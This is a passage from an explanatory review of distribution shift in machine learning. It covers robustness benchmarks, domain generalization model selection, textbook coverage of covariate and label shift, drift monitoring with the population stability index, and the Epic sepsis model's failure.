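A newer network, ResNet-50, scored 76.7%, so it made roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. But on clean images it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%. If AlexNet's error rate on some corruption is 80% and ResNet-50's is 61%, ResNet-50 is more accurate, but the corruption has added about 37 percentage points to the error rate of each. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score based on the increase in error, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

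"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages researchers from training on the corruptions used in its tests, because the aim is to measure how well networks handle new ones. Keeping the test corruptions new was easy when networks learned only from ImageNet's training images.

### DomainBed and the choice of model

Researchers proposed many methods for domain generalization but tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with eight specialized methods under the same conditions. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several domains. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

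*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found that plain training beat the best published average on the four datasets where it made this comparison. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, plain training scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the previous best. The paper attributes this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Other methods might also gain from these changes, but in the controlled comparison none beat plain training by more than a point on average.

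The comparison also depended on how a developer chooses among the 20 settings. Without data from the test domain, there is no obvious way to do this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** repeatedly trains without one of the training domains and measures accuracy on it.
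- **The oracle** uses labelled examples from the test domain. A real developer in this setting wouldn't have them, so these results are only for comparison.

In one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, the relationship between a digit's colour and its label differs between domains. The table gives percentage accuracies. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain.

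| Rule | Plain training, all datasets | Best specialized method, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM is 12 points better than plain training when both are tuned on the test domain (the "oracle"), but no better when both are tuned on validation data from the training domains. Someone who tuned IRM on the test domain and plain training on the training domains would report an 18-point improvement.

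A simplified example shows why the rule for choosing a method's settings matters. Suppose colour predicts a digit's label correctly 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test domain. Shape is right 75% of the time in all three. Training-domain validation selects a model that uses colour, which averages 85% across the training domains but scores 10% on the test. Leaving out one training domain at a time also selects this model, because colour predicts the label well in both. Only the oracle, which validates on data from the test domain, selects a model that uses shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

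The problem also affects methods for removing a known bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined corrected models on the Follicles dataset. When an automatic tool labeled the misleading feature, validation scores had no meaningful relationship to test scores, and choosing the model with the best validation score was about as good as choosing at random. With the true labels, the relationship was still fragile, but the model with the best validation score generalized best.

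### Do source and target accuracy rise together?

If better accuracy on the source always meant better accuracy on the target, choosing a model would be easy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models and found this pattern on many datasets. They plotted each model's source accuracy against its target accuracy after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points then lay close to a straight line:

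Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy on the source has 69% on the target, and one with 98% on the source has 94% on the target. The shift lowers both models' accuracy but doesn't change their ranking.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on a new set of similar photographs, and 98.4% for the WILDS satellite images. The pattern held for old and new kinds of model and for different amounts of training. It is much more regular than the loose bounds of domain adaptation theory would suggest. It also helps explain DomainBed's results, because a larger, better-tuned network should improve on both distributions.

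Miller and colleagues reported exceptions too. On the WILDS tumour images, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points and retrained the last layer of each on the tumour images, for between 1 and 10 passes through the data. Within nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the training hospitals rose. The differences in accuracy at the training hospitals were small, but the pattern became obvious when they also trained classifiers that were penalised for relying on the same features as one another. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four of five other datasets.

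They think earlier studies missed this by testing too narrow a range of models. The inverse pattern disappeared from their own data when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes.

Both results can be correct, because the relationship between source and target accuracy depends on the shift. In the coloured digits example, a model that relies more on colour does better on the source and worse on the target. Blurring every digit would probably make all models worse without reversing their order. When the order does reverse, a researcher who keeps only the models with the best source accuracy will not see that the others do better on the target. Gokhale's course includes Teney and colleagues' paper in the readings for topic 12, ten topics after DomainBed.

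### Do the benchmarks test spurious correlations?

A spurious correlation is a relationship in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, most cows in the training images stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a model could learn to recognize the background. To expose this mistake, a benchmark needs images of cows on sand or camels on grass. Blurred photographs of cows on grass would only make the task harder.

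Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues worked out when a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious correlations in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). Under those conditions, source and target accuracy should not rise together. On most leading benchmarks they do, so these benchmarks are poor tests of methods for avoiding spurious correlations. Plain training may have done well partly because its main weakness, relying on such correlations, didn't lower its scores. An earlier paper, *Spawrious* (2023), made a similar point about the WILDS satellite images. Region is associated with label in the training data, but the test images are just newer and don't reverse that association.

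Some of the necessary test images may already be in the benchmarks, mixed in with easier ones. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which target examples each one got right. They then searched for large subsets of those examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse, and checked the result with models they hadn't used in the search.

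For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. Such subsets made up about half of the toxic comments and a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of PACS.

MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Those models could still be right about most of those patients, and no worse than other models on some of them. Suppose model A is right about 80 of 100 images and model B about 75. If we remove 23 images that favour A, all of which A got right and 13 of which B got right, the order reverses, with A right about 57 of the remaining 77 and B about 62.

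With only two models, the reversal could be an accident of selection. The evidence is stronger because the reversal also held for models outside the search and did not appear in random subsets. The wildlife subset also made sense to a human viewer, since it included partly hidden animals and infrared photographs, while the excluded images looked more like those in training. Mislabelled images could still contribute to the reversal, because a better model would more often give the true label and be marked wrong.

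### Has the model already seen the test?

ImageNet-C was designed to test networks that hadn't been trained on corrupted images. Huge collections of web images already include blurred and noisy pictures, so such images are no longer new to models trained on those collections. Removing copies of the test images from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still learn to recognize sketches, for example, from other sketches.

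*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, performs when trained only on photographs. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish photographs from drawings, paintings and similar images, then used it to select 57 million photographs from a web collection. A CLIP model trained only on these classified 17.8% of drawings and similar images correctly, compared with 39.6% for one trained on 57 million random images from the same collection. The first model did slightly better on photographs, with 39.7% against 37.0%, so it wasn't weaker in general.

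Replacing 13 million of the photographs with drawings and similar images raised accuracy on that kind of image to 40.8%. More than half of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings therefore came from training on drawings. This is a good solution for someone who needs to classify drawings, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of image that is rare on the web.

Pretraining also complicates newer results on DomainBed. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) points out that higher scores may come from better pretrained models rather than better methods. It splits the images in five DomainBed datasets by how well a pretrained model already matches each one with its label, so that researchers can test methods separately on the poorly matched images. Among the images with the very lowest match scores, most of the labels were wrong.

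Another option is to invent stranger images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Models' performance varied much more on these than on ImageNet-C, and the best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants. But distortions that are less like anything on the web may also be less like what a deployed model will encounter. The shifts in WILDS were chosen for their relevance to real uses, and it is hard to find shifts that are both relevant in this way and unlike anything on the web.

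### What the scores leave out

Students can use benchmarks to measure and reproduce a model's failure under distribution shift, and to compare remedies fairly. They also learn from DomainBed to distrust an improvement over a badly tuned baseline.

But accuracy alone doesn't show why a classifier fails. Suppose two animal classifiers each get 60% of the test photographs right, but one fails on blurred images and the other fails on cows standing on sand. Sharper photographs would help only the first. Gokhale's course teaches ways to investigate the causes of failure, including Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classification. It covers these methods under interpretability, eight topics after DomainBed.

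The scores also count each prediction separately and don't test what a system would do next if it could act on its mistake. In the video game with the moved coin, a benchmark that recorded only whether the agent reached the coin would give zero both to an agent that fell into the first pit and to one that skilfully ran past the coin to the end of the level.

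## What do general machine learning textbooks say about shift?

General textbooks devote little space to shift. The print edition of *Dive into Deep Learning*, by Aston Zhang, Zachary Lipton, Mu Li and Alexander Smola, covers it in 13 of about 540 pages. Murphy's advanced volume of *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) covers it in 36 of 1,360.

The shorter treatment, by Zhang and co-authors, is the better place to start because it works through its methods and also covers models whose decisions change the data. It comes at the end of their chapter on linear classification, so students read about failures in deployment before they have built a network with hidden layers.

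### What flipped labels rule out

The section, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, bases its claim that learning is impossible under arbitrary shift on the case described earlier, in which every cat and dog label flips:

p_T(x) = p_S(x), but p_T(y|x) = 1 − p_S(y|x).

If the labels flip, a classifier that labeled 95% of source images correctly will label only 5% of target images correctly. Without target labels, any method must produce the same classifier whether or not the labels have flipped, so no method can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

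Ben-David's impossibility examples relied on target inputs that never occurred in the source. Here the target could contain exactly the same images as the source, so even a source that covers every target input isn't enough.

If either all the labels had flipped or none had, one labelled target image would almost be enough to tell which. But if any subset of the labels could flip, we would learn nothing about the other images from that one label.

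For this reason the authors offer no general correction for concept shift. If the task suddenly changed from telling cats from dogs to telling white animals from black ones, they would collect new labels and start again. They consider such extreme changes rare, though they cite no evidence. For slow changes, they suggest training the existing network a little further on new data. One of their examples of slow change is a traffic camera whose lens wears out. That looks more like covariate shift by their own definitions, because the images get worse but their correct labels stay the same.

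Real cases of shift are often hard to classify. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes an actual startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had blood from patients but struggled to get it from healthy men of the same age, so it used university students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without learning anything about the disease.

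The book calls this extreme covariate shift. On its forum, in the thread *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a reader asked whether it was really label shift. Neither name fits well. Label shift requires healthy people's blood to look the same in training as in use, but the healthy people in training were students, whose blood differs from that of healthy older men. Covariate shift requires p(y|x) to stay the same, but in the startup's data almost everyone with an older man's blood was ill, which would not be true in use. Storkey's "sample selection bias" comes closer. The book is right that conventional methods were unlikely to help, since the data contained no healthy older men to upweight.

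### Correcting label shift with a confusion matrix

The most useful method in the section assumes label shift and estimates how common each class has become, using only the model's predictions on unlabelled target data.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease. The developer tests it on 1,000 held-out patients from the source, of whom 100 are ill. It calls 80 of the ill patients ill, and also 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Dividing each count by the number of patients who are truly ill or truly healthy gives the confusion matrix C:

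| | Truly ill | Truly healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted ill | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Predicted healthy | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Under label shift these rates stay the same, because ill patients still look like ill patients and healthy ones like healthy ones. Now suppose the classifier calls 24% of new patients ill. If s is the share who really are ill, then

0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24,

so s = 0.2. The disease has become twice as common, although the share of positive predictions has risen only from 17% to 24%. With k classes there are k such equations, which the authors write as C p(y) = μ, where μ lists the share of predictions in each class.

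Each class's importance weight is its new frequency divided by its old one, which gives 0.2/0.1 = 2 for ill patients and 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 for healthy ones. The developer then retrains the classifier with these weights.

This is the same calculation that recovered the share of spam from the share of long emails. The classifier makes it practical for complicated inputs by reducing each image or medical record to one of k predictions. The developer then only has to compare a few frequencies, whereas estimating weights for covariate shift means comparing whole images.

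Zhang and co-authors point out that label shift and covariate shift can hold together when the input fully determines the label. If every email were unmistakably spam or legitimate, p(y|x) would always be 0 or 1, so sending more spam wouldn't change it. They recommend treating such problems as label shift because the calculation is much simpler.

Students should be careful with the definition of C. An older online release defines each entry as a fraction of all predictions, which would make the top row in the example 0.08 and 0.09 instead of 0.8 and 0.1. Solving the equations would then give 2 for the ill patients, which is already the importance weight and not a frequency. Following the instructions in the text and dividing it by the old frequency would give a weight of 20.

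The textbook lists three conditions: the classifier must be reasonably accurate, the target data must contain no new classes, and the label shift assumption must hold. It calls the last condition the strongest of the three.

- **Accuracy** matters because solving for s involves dividing by the difference between the two rates in the top row. Here that is 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the share of positive predictions becomes an error of about 1.4 points in s. If the classifier called 30% of ill patients ill and 25% of healthy ones, the same error would become 20 points.
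- **The assumption** can fail without any warning. Suppose the disease is no more common than before, but a cold is going round and the classifier now calls about 18% of healthy patients ill. It would again make about 24% positive predictions, and the method would again report that the disease had doubled.

When the assumption does hold, the same matrix gives the classifier's new error rate without new labels. The classifier misses 20% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, so its error rises from 11% to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 12%. In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues showed that one can still estimate the expected loss without labels when class frequencies keep changing, and used this to adapt a model continually.

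The last step, retraining with weights, is less reliable for deep networks. Lipton and Jonathon Byrd had found in 2019 that the effect of such weights fades as a network trains, but the section doesn't warn students about this. An alternative is to correct the network's probabilities without retraining it. In the example, this means multiplying the odds of illness by 2/0.89, or about 2.25, so a patient with a 40% chance of being ill under the old frequencies has a 60% chance under the new ones.

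### Shoes, loans and patrols

All of these methods belong to the "passive prediction setting", the book's term for cases where the data change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. In the book's loan example, using the model changes the data. A lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and applicants in sneakers tend to default, so it starts lending only to people in Oxfords. Applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any better at repaying.

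Suppose half of the original applicants wore Oxfords and half wore sneakers. If 80% of those in Oxfords would repay a loan and 40% of those in sneakers would, then 60% would repay overall. Once everyone wears Oxfords, only 60% will repay, but the model still predicts 80%.

Both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed, so neither standard correction works. Reweighting for covariate shift would give everyone in Oxfords a weight of 2, which leaves their predicted chance of repayment at 80%. The confusion matrix method does worse. If wearing Oxfords counts as a prediction of repayment, the model originally predicted repayment for two thirds of repayers and a quarter of defaulters. It now predicts repayment for everyone, so the equation gives a repayment rate of 180%, which is impossible and at least makes the error visible.

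With a passive change, the target distribution is the same whichever model the developer chooses. Here it depends on the model f, so the risk becomes

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p_f(x, y).

Testing the model on held-out old applications cannot reveal the problem, because those applicants chose their shoes before the model existed. Even the best available model for the old data could perform poorly on the data that results from its use.

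Retraining may only move the problem to another feature. Shoes would no longer distinguish between applicants, so a new model might use briefcases instead, and applicants would buy briefcases. The lender would also never find out whether the people it had turned away would have repaid. Features that applicants can't change without also becoming more likely to repay would be more reliable, but the lender can't identify them from historical data alone.

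The other main example is predictive policing, in which patrol decisions affect which crimes get into the data. Police send more patrols to areas with more recorded crime, the patrols discover more crime there, and the model learns from the new records.

Whether the imbalance grows with each round, as the text describes, depends on how police respond to the predictions. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, police discover crimes in proportion to their patrols, and one neighbourhood starts with 60% of the patrols and so supplies 60% of the records. If police then allocate patrols in proportion to the records, the split stays at 60:40 and the data appear to confirm it. The gap grows only if police respond more than proportionally, such as by concentrating patrols wherever the model predicts the most crime.

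The section then sorts learning problems partly by how the environment responds to what a system does. At one end, a cat detector in a cat flap never changes once installed. Further along, a controller for a coffee boiler has to allow for how much it has already heated the water. At the other end is reinforcement learning, where other drivers may react to an autonomous car by cooperating with it or trying to cause an accident. The section also notes that a strategy that works in a fixed environment may fail in one that adapts, as when a trader's profitable opportunity disappears because the trader exploits it. It does not discuss what goal such a system might have learned.

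These pages raise the problem but don't teach a method for it. In one exercise, readers consider what users and advertisers might do if a search engine changed its behaviour. A Technion seminar on the subject distinguishes causes that the textbook doesn't. It lists shift induced by a model, strategic behaviour by users and deliberate manipulation of inputs separately from natural drift. Huyen's lecture notes for engineers also include a section on feedback loops.

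### Murphy, Varshney and Raschka

Murphy's chapter 19, "Beyond the iid assumption", covers far more methods. According to the MIT Press contents list, the chapter includes most of the subjects that the specialist surveys treat separately, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, domain adaptation, domain generalization and continual learning. The chapter also has a section on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

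The chapter covers so many subjects that each gets little space. Methods for label shift get less than a page, and the whole section on robustness to shift gets about one page. The chapter is so brief on each method that it is more useful for finding out which methods exist than for learning one from scratch. Calibration and conformal prediction are covered earlier, in a chapter on evaluating predictions.

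Chapter 19 is the last chapter in the book's "Prediction" part. It has no heading about shift caused by a model's own decisions. Reinforcement learning comes about 400 pages later, in the "Action" part.

Murphy also co-wrote *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), which extends label shift to changes in how often each combination of class and group occurs. In the example of cows and camels, the combinations are "cow on grass", "cow on sand" and so on. If cows on sand become more common but look the same as before, a model can adjust to the new frequencies instead of having to ignore the background altogether.

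Chapter 9 of Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, published independently in 2022, classes distribution shift as a form of epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. The chapter opens with a fictional Indian phone company that offers credit in several African countries. Manning had planned an edition titled *Trust in Machine Learning* for experienced data scientists and engineers, but dropped it.

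Varshney (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, distinguishes this from risk, where the odds are known. This distinction resembles the earlier one between model uncertainty and data uncertainty, except that collecting more of this year's email wouldn't remove uncertainty about next year's. The classification also fits the loan example poorly, because the lender doesn't know how people will respond to a policy that the lender itself chooses.

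Varshney covers prior probability shift, covariate shift and concept drift twice, first under "adaptation" and then under "robustness". This suits someone working on a real problem, who needs to know which type of shift to expect and whether to adapt to a known target or prepare for an unknown one.

Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, answers 30 questions in short chapters, and chapter 23 is about types of shift. All of that chapter's examples are about a spam filter. Besides covariate shift, label shift and concept drift, Raschka includes "domain shift", a change in both p(x) and p(y|x). By this definition, the loan example is a domain shift.

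The chapter misprints the definition of label shift as a change in p(y) while p(y|x) stays the same. The second term should be p(x|y), and the printed version fits the covariate shift in the earlier spam example. Raschka's illustration of label shift is correct. If a filter trained on 50% spam is used where only 10% of email is spam, spam should get a weight of 0.2 and legitimate email 1.8. Raschka recommends such weights for a developer who has an idea of the new frequencies, and the confusion matrix is one way to get them.

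One of the chapter's two exercises asks how to detect these shifts without labels, which isn't always possible.

| | Place in the book | Types of shift | Methods | Exercises or code | Model's own effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dive into Deep Learning* | Section 4.7, 13 pages | Covariate, label, concept | Weighting, confusion matrix, further training | Four exercises, two of them programming tasks; no code | Yes, with loans and policing |
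| Murphy | Chapter 19, 36 pages | "Four main types", selection bias, drift | Detection, robustness, adaptation, continual learning | No exercises listed; code online | No heading for it |
| Varshney | Chapter 9 | Prior probability, covariate, concept drift | Detection, adaptation, robustness | None listed | No heading for it |
| Raschka | Chapter 23 of 30 | Covariate, label, concept drift, domain | Weighting, monitoring, retraining | Two questions; no code | No |

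*Dive into Deep Learning* is the only one of the four with programming exercises on shift, in which students build a detector and a corrector for covariate shift. The text gives the steps, including a cap on the weights. Oddly, the section contains no code, even though the book was designed, according to its *Preface*, to mix executable code with equations and text.

### Other textbooks

Whether students learn about shift can depend on which textbook their course uses. MIT lists both of Murphy's volumes as primary textbooks for a graduate machine learning course. According to Penguin Random House, the introductory volume covers transfer learning and has exercises at the end of each chapter. However, the chapter on shift is in the advanced volume.

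In more specialized textbooks, the role of shift depends on the book's subject. Packt's *Being robust against dataset shift* is one section of a book on Bayesian deep learning, and it treats shift as an application of the book's methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), which shares its title with Varshney's book, gives shift much more weight. Generalization to new distributions is the first of its four main topics, which also include explaining a model's decisions and measuring its uncertainty.

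## What are engineers and clinicians told to do about shift?

Textbook corrections assume that the type of shift is known. Engineers who run a model and clinicians who act on its output must first notice that something has changed.

Huyen's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) begins with a company that hired consultants to build a model predicting how much of each grocery item it would need the next week. The model did well at first, but a year later it was overestimating demand for some items, which expired, and underestimating demand for others, which lost the company sales. Staff corrected the predictions by hand until the predictions became too bad to use. The text is a lecture note from a Stanford course, and Huyen expands on it in the book *Designing Machine Learning Systems*.

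Huyen observes that such systems "often fail silently". Unlike a crashed server, a bad sales forecast produces no error message and looks like any other forecast until the week is over.

### Late labels and proxy measures

How soon an engineer can measure accuracy depends on the task. At Google Maps, engineers can check a predicted journey time as soon as the journey ends. A clothing service may wait weeks for customers to try on what it recommended. Bank customers typically have one to three months to dispute a payment. Huyen warns that by the time a bank discovers a fault in its fraud model, the missed fraud may have bankrupted a small business.

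Some labels depend on how long the engineer waits. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who see an advert eventually click on it, 80 within five minutes. An engineer who stops waiting after five minutes and counts everyone else as uninterested will record a click rate of 8% instead of 10%. If people become slower to click and only 60 do so in time, the recorded rate falls to 6%, even though 100 people still eventually click.

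*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook that accompanies a Carnegie Mellon course, suggests several substitutes for labels that arrive promptly. The main example is a video-call service that uses a language model to write meeting minutes.

| Method | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label a sample | Pay people to mark the action items in some transcripts | Expensive, and may invade privacy |
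| Ask users | Ask after a few calls whether the summary was useful | Annoying if frequent |
| Accept complaints | Provide a button for inaccurate summaries | Misses many problems and all successes |
| Record corrections | Count how many summaries people edit | People may be adding something they discussed after the call |
| Observe behaviour | Check whether people stop sharing the minutes | People may stop for other reasons |
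| Shadow execution | Compare the follow-up meetings the model would schedule with those people schedule | Works only while people still do the task themselves |

Most of these are proxy metrics, which tend to change with accuracy but don't measure it directly. With the filter that flags every long email, 10% of all email was legitimate but flagged in training, and the concept shift raises this to 18%. If users report 5% of these mistakes, reports rise from 0.5% to 0.9% of all email, which gives the engineer a clear warning. But if users have meanwhile stopped checking their spam folders and report only 3% of mistakes, reports rise only to 0.54%, and the change is easy to miss. Kästner recommends tracking several proxies and looking at their trends.

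The same methods apply to language models, although there is often no single correct summary to compare with. Kästner also recommends testing changes, such as a new prompt, on a small share of users, though the samples have to be large enough. In one of the book's examples, 15% of 2,158 users corrected the old model's minutes, but only two of 20 users (10%) corrected the new model's. Even if the new model were no better, there would be about a 40% chance of two or fewer corrections.

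In a canary release, the developer gives a new version to under 1% of ordinary users, then to 5% and 20%, and withdraws it if the measurements get worse. This protects users from a bad update, but it can't detect a shift that harms the old and new versions equally.

### The population stability index

While engineers wait for labels, they can monitor the inputs. Huyen reports that most drift detection in industry does this, often with simple statistics such as a feature's mean. Another common measure, which banks have long used for credit scores, is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts inputs into categories and compares each category's share in training, eᵢ, with its current share, aᵢ:

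PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ).

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. Under the covariate shift in the spam example, long emails rise from 20% to 60%, so

PSI = (0.6 − 0.2) ln 3 + (0.4 − 0.8) ln 0.5 ≈ 0.44 + 0.28 = 0.72.

| | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.72 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Error of the filter that flags long emails (18% in training) | 34% | 26% | 28% |
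| Error of the filter that flags nothing (18% in training) | 34% | 10% | 50% |

The PSI is zero under the concept shift because email lengths have not changed, even though nine in ten of the long emails that the first filter flags are now legitimate. The label shift barely raises the PSI to the level at which an engineer would start to watch more closely, but it raises the second filter's error to 50%. So a large PSI is a reason to investigate, but engineers cannot take a small one as evidence that a model still works.

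Huyen also suggests monitoring predictions, because they are usually single numbers and easy to compare. This wouldn't help with the concept shift either, because the first filter flags 20% of email both before and after the shift, and the second flags none.

Engineers who detect a change can still misidentify it. Huyen's lecture note describes a breast cancer dataset that contains more women over 40 than the population where the model will be used. Huyen calls this both covariate shift and label shift because a patient with cancer is supposedly equally likely to be over 40 in either group. This is wrong, since a group with more older women also has more older women among its cancer patients. Similarly, the covariate shift in the spam example raised the share of long emails among spam from 56% to 88%. An engineer who applied the confusion matrix correction for label shift to the spam example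 would estimate that about 110% of the email was spam.

### False alarms

A company may have hundreds of models, each with hundreds of features. If it checks 100 features in each of 100 models every day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 100 false alarms a day. Many genuine changes are also harmless. Huyen warns of "alert fatigue", in which a team receives so many trivial alerts that it ignores them.

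PSI also depends on sample size. With ten categories and 100 emails in each of the two samples, PSI averages about 0.18 even if nothing has changed, because the shares vary by chance. With 10,000 emails in each, the average is about 0.002. A fixed alarm level is therefore much more likely to raise a false alarm with small samples than with large ones.

Statistical significance tests, by contrast, can flag very small shifts when samples are large. If the share of long emails rises from 20% to 21%, two samples of 100,000 emails will show a highly significant difference, although the PSI is only 0.0006. Huyen suggests worrying about differences that show up in a small sample and usually ignoring those that need a huge one. That makes sense for changes in inputs, but in medicine even a rare kind of error may matter.

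Some apparent shifts come from faults in the software. The chief technology officer of a monitoring company told Huyen that, by their estimate, human error caused 80% of the drifts its service detected. Kästner gives the example of a shop's till that starts recording weights in kilograms instead of pounds after an update. Every recorded weight falls by more than half, so a monitor would report a large change in the inputs even though customers are buying the same food. The right response is to fix the units, because retraining would hide the fault until someone changed the units back.

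In a survey published by fortiss, a German research institute, 188 practitioners from 25 countries generally considered deploying and monitoring models both relevant and difficult. According to Kästner, the main practical difficulty in monitoring for drift is choosing the alarm level.

### When to retrain

Many companies retrain their models on a schedule, such as daily or quarterly, and Huyen says they often choose the interval by "gut feelings". Kästner suggests retraining when accuracy in use falls below a set level, if the company can measure that accuracy.

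Engineers also have to decide which data to train on. Kästner advises keeping the old examples after covariate shift and adding new ones, but relabelling or replacing the old ones after concept shift. Under the concept shift in the spam example, a model trained on equal numbers of old and new long emails would predict that 30% of them are spam, which is wrong for both periods.

Updating the existing model on new data takes less compute than retraining from scratch. Huyen notes that many companies still have to retrain from scratch because the updated model doesn't perform well enough.

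Some design choices reduce how often a model needs retraining. An app's exact rank in a store changes quickly, so Huyen suggests recording only whether it is in the top 10, between 11 and 100, and so on. If house prices change faster in San Francisco than in rural Arizona, a company can use a separate model for each and update the San Francisco model more often. However, the broader ranks contain less information, and each separate model has less data.

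Retraining can make matters worse when the model influences its own labels, as in the loan example. Huyen describes a music service that ranks song A slightly above song B. More people click on A because they see it first, so the next model ranks A even higher. One remedy is to randomize the order for some users. If each song gets clicks from 12% of users when it comes first and 8% when it comes second, the songs are equally popular and the difference is due to position. Another remedy is to include position as an input in training, then set it to the same value for every song when making predictions. Huyen's remedies are a useful supplement to *Dive into Deep Learning*.

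### A sepsis alarm in the pandemic

Clinicians usually can't retrain a model or look at its inputs in bulk. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, explains what clinicians can do instead.

Their main example is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off because the COVID-19 pandemic was causing false alerts.

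Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* attributes this failure to a change in patients' demographics. Finlayson and colleagues also mention demographics, but add that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose 40 of a hospital's 200 patients with fever have bacterial sepsis. If 200 more patients arrive with fever from COVID-19 and none has bacterial sepsis, the share falls from 20% to 10%. For a model whose inputs include fever but not the virus, this is concept shift. If the virus were also an input, and the training data had included it, the same event could be covariate shift.

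The letter groups the causes of shift into three kinds:

- **Technology**, such as a new software supplier.
- **Population and setting**, such as patients with different demographics.
- **Behaviour**, such as new financial incentives that change what staff record.

This grouping suits clinicians because they can observe these events without knowing statistics. But it doesn't identify the type of shift. A new payment rule, for example, could change which patients a hospital admits, which diagnoses it records for the same patients, or both.

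Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to notice when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgement, and to consider whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. They say hospitals should make it easy to report concerns and should tell those who do what happened as a result. In the supplement to their letter, they recommend a governance committee with varied expertise to work with the model's developers on a checklist and ongoing monitoring.

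### How accurate was the sepsis model?

The Michigan model had problems before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues studied 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis that included clinical signs as well as diagnosis codes. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

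With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also added little to what clinicians already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

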